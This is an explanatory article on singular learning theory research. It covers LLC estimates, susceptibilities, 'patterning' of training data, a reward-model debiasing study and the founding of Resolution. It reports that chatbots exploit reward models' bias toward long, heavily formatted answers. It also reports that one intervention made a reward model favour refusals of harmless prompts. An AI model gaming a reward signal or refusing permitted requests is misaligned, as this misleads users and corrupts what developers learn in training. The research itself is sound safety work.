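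They then measured the causal effect and steepness of all 144 components at every checkpoint. Causal effect is how much the predictions change if the component's output is set to zero. Steepness is how quickly the predictions change, on average, as the component's weights move away from their trained values. If geometry reveals when a mechanism forms, the two measures should change at the same times. After adjusting for overall loss, weight size and training step, the median correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components.

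Much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's steepness with the median causal effect of all the components, instead of with its own, the correlation was still 0.50. This is because a component's steepness depends heavily on its surroundings. If later components start to rely more on its output, moving its weights has a larger effect, even if those weights haven't changed. The team calculated that a component's own weights accounted for only about a fifth of the changes in its steepness. Steepness can therefore show that the model is changing, but it is a poor guide to which part is responsible. The correlation was only slightly higher inside the bracket circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49).

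Steepness is also ordinary curvature, which researchers could measure without SLT. A count of the directions in which the data constrain a component is closer to the LLC. This count was more specific to each component, but within the circuit its changes had a correlation of just 0.09 with changes in causal effect. The circuit's components were getting stronger along directions that the data already constrained, so there were few new directions to count. For researchers who hope to spot circuits as they form, this weak correlation outweighs the reassuring 0.51.

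With the recommended settings, the standard sampler moved the weights much too far. Ji and colleagues measured moves of about three to seven times the weights' typical size, and none of 48 runs ended in the region where the model's predictions are preserved. At the smaller of two step sizes, at least 21 of 24 estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The sampler had in effect trained the model further on the test batch. At the larger step size, some runs diverged. Keeping the weights close would have required a pull about 7,000 times stronger than recommended, which would have overwhelmed the influence of the data. The team instead drew small random changes directly and kept only those that preserved the predictions.

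In another set of runs, with a much weaker pull, the estimates did follow one aspect of the model's development, its growing ability to track the distance to the last unmatched bracket. The correlation was 0.46 over the whole of training but 0.02 from one checkpoint to the next. The estimates therefore captured the overall trend but didn't show when changes occurred, which is needed to locate stage boundaries.

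These results show that researchers need to check how far the sampler has travelled before they interpret an estimate at this scale. They don't directly refute what Timaeus reported, because Ji and colleagues used the sampler without the adaptive step sizes and studied one model on one artificial task, which it had only partly learned. Even their more careful local estimates were much less informative on natural text. At the last checkpoint, the estimates' correlation with causal effect was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in ordinary documents, where the researchers had not identified the circuit.

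Using the LLC as a warning system poses a further problem. The heads that began to cooperate in LM2 look like an early sign of induction, but Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability published in November, found that this is typical, and that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour comes from researchers working backwards through saved checkpoints. The survey also calls the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective", since researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

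## From detecting stages to choosing training data

### How data shape behaviour

Knowing when a model changes does not tell developers how to alter that change. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gave the agenda the wider aim of understanding how patterns in the training data become structures inside a model, and how those structures determine its behaviour in new situations. Timaeus described this as a chain in which the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape guides training, and training determines which algorithms the model ends up with. Transitions became one source of evidence among several, and generalisation became the central concern, as Kosoy had wanted.

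The argument starts from the coin example, where good results in training did not reveal which procedure the agent had learned. Most alignment methods influence that procedure only indirectly. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or reward the answers people prefer, and hope that the right structure forms. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard all of these methods as ways of shaping the training data.

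The free energy formula gives a reason to doubt that this will always work. In the earlier numerical example, the simple solution A beat the more accurate solution B until there were about 7,100 data points. Suppose A is a misaligned shortcut and B is the behaviour the developers intended. A Bayesian learner with fewer than about 7,100 data points would settle on the shortcut, even though B fits the data better. This is only a possibility for real training, because the argument again assumes that SGD behaves enough like Bayesian learning.

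Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answered two objections. The first was that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They replied that engineers also built the first steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to dangerous pressures. The second was that nobody will ever understand large networks well enough. They replied that researchers have already found a good deal of structure in them, but granted that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. The steam engine comparison is a good argument for having some theory, but gives little reason to favor SLT in particular or to expect the theory in time.

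The programme has two halves, called "learning to read" and "learning to write". Reading means inferring a model's structure, and writing means choosing training data to produce a desired structure.

### Susceptibilities

The main tool for reading came two months later. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an outside field. They used it to describe how strongly a neural network responds to a small change in its training data.

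Suppose that a fraction h of the data comes from a new source, such as computer code, and the rest from the original mix. Pick one component of the network, such as an attention head, and let φ be the rise in overall loss when that head's weights move away from their trained values while all the other weights stay put. The average of φ over the posterior near the trained model is closely related to the head's refined LLC. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes as h increases from zero:

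χ = (1/nβ) ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The angle brackets stand for the posterior average, n is the number of data points, and β sets how widely the posterior spreads. ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original mix.

The right-hand side makes χ practical to measure because nobody has to retrain the model on the new mix. The sampler moves the head's weights around near their trained values, and the researchers record φ and ΔL at each point. They estimate χ as the negative of the covariance between the two. This works because adding data from the new source lowers the posterior weight of any setting that does badly on that source. If those settings also have a high φ, the average of φ falls. For example, if φ is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 at three points and ΔL is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the covariance is about 0.0013, so χ is about −0.0013.

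The new source can be as small as a single token in its context, which gives one number for each pair of head and token. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before interpreting the sign. A negative value then means that disturbing the head in ways that hurt the model overall also tends to make the token less likely, which suggests that the head helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

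They tried this on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier studies, taking 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and looking for the main patterns in the table of numbers this produced. The largest pattern, shared by nearly all heads, accounted for more than 95% of the variation and had to do with where words begin and end. The second separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in each of four separately trained models. A third was loosely related to matching brackets. The method grouped the induction heads correctly without being told which heads they were. But the circuit's pattern made up only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers could recognise it because they already knew the circuit, and an unfamiliar circuit of that size would be easy to overlook.

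### Fins and clusters

In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), George Wang and three colleagues followed the same small model through training. They drew each token as a point, placing tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. As training went on, the cloud of points came to resemble an animal's body. Its long axis ran from tokens the model as a whole promotes to tokens it suppresses, and it thickened from back to belly as the induction circuit formed. Models trained from other random starting points developed in much the same way.

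The cloud also developed an unexpected "spacing fin", made up of spaces and line breaks that follow many others. The researchers thought it showed that the model counts these characters. Shapes in such plots can be artefacts of the plotting method, but a later experiment linked this one to the training text. When Wang and Murfet removed long runs of spaces from the text, the fin lost its orderly shape. When they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a new fin appeared for brackets.

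In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a standard language model with 14 million parameters, and used a clustering algorithm instead of visual inspection. They found 510 interpretable clusters among 780,000 tokens in context. One cluster contained words that start a sentence, and another contained commas in lists of email addresses. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for emphasis fell into different clusters. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

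To check the clusters, Gordon and colleagues compared them with features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal signals into simpler parts. Half of the clusters had a match. This is encouraging because the two methods have little in common, but the comparison is rough because the features came from a different model, with 70 million parameters. It is also unclear whether the unmatched clusters reflect structure that autoencoders miss.

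### Working backwards to the data

A susceptibility predicts how a change in the data will affect the model. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, which the machine learning conference ICML accepted, asked the reverse question of which change in the data would produce a desired effect. If dh is a list of small changes to the weights of the training examples, and dμ the list of resulting changes in the model's measured structure, then, leaving out a constant factor,

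dμ = χ dh

where χ is now the whole table of susceptibilities. Patterning starts from the desired dμ and solves for dh:

dh = χ† dμ

There are usually far more training examples than measurements, so many different reweightings would produce the same change in the measurements. The pseudo-inverse of the table, written χ†, gives the smallest one. For a single measurement and two examples with susceptibilities of 3 and 4, the smallest reweighting that raises the measurement by 1 adds 0.12 to the weight of the first example and 0.16 to the weight of the second, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

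Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They targeted the second pattern in the table, for which applying the formula just means reweighting tokens by how strongly they show that pattern. They multiplied the training loss on tokens that showed it strongly, mostly repeats of earlier sequences, by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting.

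| Weight of the tokens | Induction heads | Variation in the second pattern (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and more strongly | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier still, and often three | 2.16% |

At weight 0, the intervention shrank the heads' responses to its target, induction patterns, to about a tenth of their normal size, but it also changed their responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The models at weights 2 and 4 had fewer such side effects. All three altered settings gave a higher loss on ordinary text than the normal one. Some side effects were likely from the start because the second pattern contrasts induction with word endings and reflects the balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model.

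Predictably, a model learns little about repetition if its training ignores repeated text. Wang and Murfet did not compare their method with the obvious alternative of finding repeated sequences with a simple rule and reweighting them. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, though they expect this ratio to be lower for larger models.

Their other experiment is harder to explain away. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a model could get a perfect score either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Only testing on the missing strings could show which it did. Most models counted, and on average they got 31% of the missing strings right.

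Wang and Murfet measured which training strings would raise the LLC of one algorithm more than that of the other. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets stood out as making the nesting algorithm more complex. When many more of these were added to the data, all 100 retrained models learned to count, and their accuracy on the missing strings fell to 0.4%. Strings with nearly equal counts were expected to make the counting algorithm more complex. Adding them raised accuracy to 49.7%, but the LLC fell for both algorithms, and fell further for nesting. The method therefore predicted the direction of both accuracy changes but the mechanism of only the first. Both algorithms give the same answer on every added string, so the added data did not simply show the models the right answers for the missing strings.

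*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction of the same kind on a 15-million-parameter transformer. The model learned from grids of filled and empty squares in which the filled squares always form a connected path from bottom to top. The researchers predicted from the model's susceptibilities that sparsely filled grids would teach this rule best. The model learned the rule faster when retrained on data skewed towards sparse grids, and more slowly when the data was skewed towards full ones.

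### Debiasing a reward model

In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied patterning to a practical problem with reward models. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and then scores the chatbot's answers. Reward models tend to favour long answers with elaborate formatting, and chatbots learn to exploit this. The researchers tried to remove this bias by reweighting the 74,508 training pairs of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

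They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark with three levels. In Easy comparisons the better answer is longer or more formatted, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the worse answer is longer or more formatted. They aimed to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. In a more detailed version, they set separate targets for five subject areas, such as chat and code. They used a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, as a check. The figures are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five training runs.

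| Test | Original | Simple target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the simple target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied less on style. But it did not become better at judging content, since its gain on Hard was about as large as its loss on Easy, and its score on Normal, where style gives no clue, dropped slightly.

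The simple target also made the reward model less accurate on prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version of these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had lowered the weights of these pairs, mostly because of the length of the preferred answer. Resetting the weights to normal reversed about two-thirds of the drop and kept the gain on Hard. Developers would struggle to trace a fault this way if they couldn't understand how the weights related to the data.

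The comparisons with other methods are less conclusive. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected badly, scoring 72.0% on Hard but 46.3% on Easy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. However, the researchers matched the spread of its weights to patterning's rather than tuning it for the best result. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs, gained up to 13.2 points on Hard, close to patterning's 14.2, though on a different reward model. SteerRM requires no training, whereas patterning took some 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, plus a full retraining for each target. Better data can improve accuracy far more than either method, as an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 40 million pairs scored 93.5% on Hard.

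The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model could be reused within the Gemma family. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. No test was fully independent, since RM-Bench supplied the target and the researchers had looked at RewardBench 2 while choosing their settings. The researchers also acknowledged that the theory covers only tiny changes, far smaller than these, and that they have little theoretical assurance about the samples behind their estimates.

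This is the agenda's most useful result so far, but it differs somewhat from developmental interpretability. The researchers sampled around one finished model without looking at its training history, and they measured its performance on a benchmark rather than studying its heads or circuits. The method is closely related to influence functions, an established way to estimate how each training example affects a model's predictions. Wang and colleagues say it can be read as a Bayesian version of them, but they did not test it against ordinary influence functions, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on SLT.

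### The targets for 2025

In early 2025 Timaeus published its goals for the year, including two joint projects with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that were due by April. One aimed to tell whether a model passes an evaluation through general ability or by having memorised the answers. Carroll and colleagues had already compared memorising and general solutions in small regression models, but that is very different from evaluating a working chatbot. Neither patterning paper cites a result from the AISI project, so its outcome is unclear.

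The other joint project aimed to find theoretical limits on how far a model can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal its weights. In October 2025, Einar Urdshals and others published *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which connects SLT to the minimum description length principle, a theory of learning as compression. Leaving aside the consequences for theft, the paper met the theoretical part of the project's target six months late.

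Timaeus also expected to develop new techniques for discovering circuits within the year, and it largely succeeded. The susceptibility paper appeared in April, as planned, and the spacing fin followed in August. But the technique has been better at recovering a known circuit than at finding new ones, because a fin is a pattern in the model's responses and does not by itself show which components do the counting.

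The target scale was tens of billions of parameters, possibly hundreds of billions. In the work described above, the largest model with measured susceptibilities had 9 billion parameters, and it was measured in September 2026. The Gemma model with 27 billion parameters only used weights taken from the smaller one.

Finally, Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for current frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The reward-model study came about a year and a half later and dealt with a stylistic bias in an open model from 2024. At its launch in 2026, Timaeus's successor wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected deep learning at the frontier. Timaeus was one of those nonprofits, so by its founders' account it missed this target.

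### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus grew quickly. It started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people, plans for up to twelve, and about $2.5 million for the year. Murfet gave up a tenured post to become its head of research.

In mid-2026 Timaeus and researchers from AISI's alignment team founded a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. Hoogland, van Wingerden and Murfet, three of the four people who wrote the July 2023 document, are also founders. The founders hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

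The founders think superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, and that the mostly experimental work at AI companies will not give good grounds for confidence before then. They want to pursue several theoretical approaches at once, any of which might fail, and to speed them up by having AI systems do much of the research. This requires a lot of computing power and security good enough for companies to share their best models, both of which a large organisation can more easily afford. They chose not to join an AI company partly so they could speak out if alignment turned out to be too hard.

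Within months, Resolution received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and $52 million of it depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The guaranteed $108 million is more than forty times Timaeus's 2025 budget, but SLT is now one of several lines of research it funds.

The founders also had a scientific reason to merge. They wrote that SLT might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour) but not the settings (what that behaviour should be). They look for the settings in scalable oversight, a field that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, for example by having two systems debate each other. The patterning experiments support this view. Wang and Murfet themselves decided which bracket algorithm to favour. In the reward-model study, a benchmark with known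 right answers defined what counted as bias, but no such benchmark exists for the behaviour of a system more capable than its developers.
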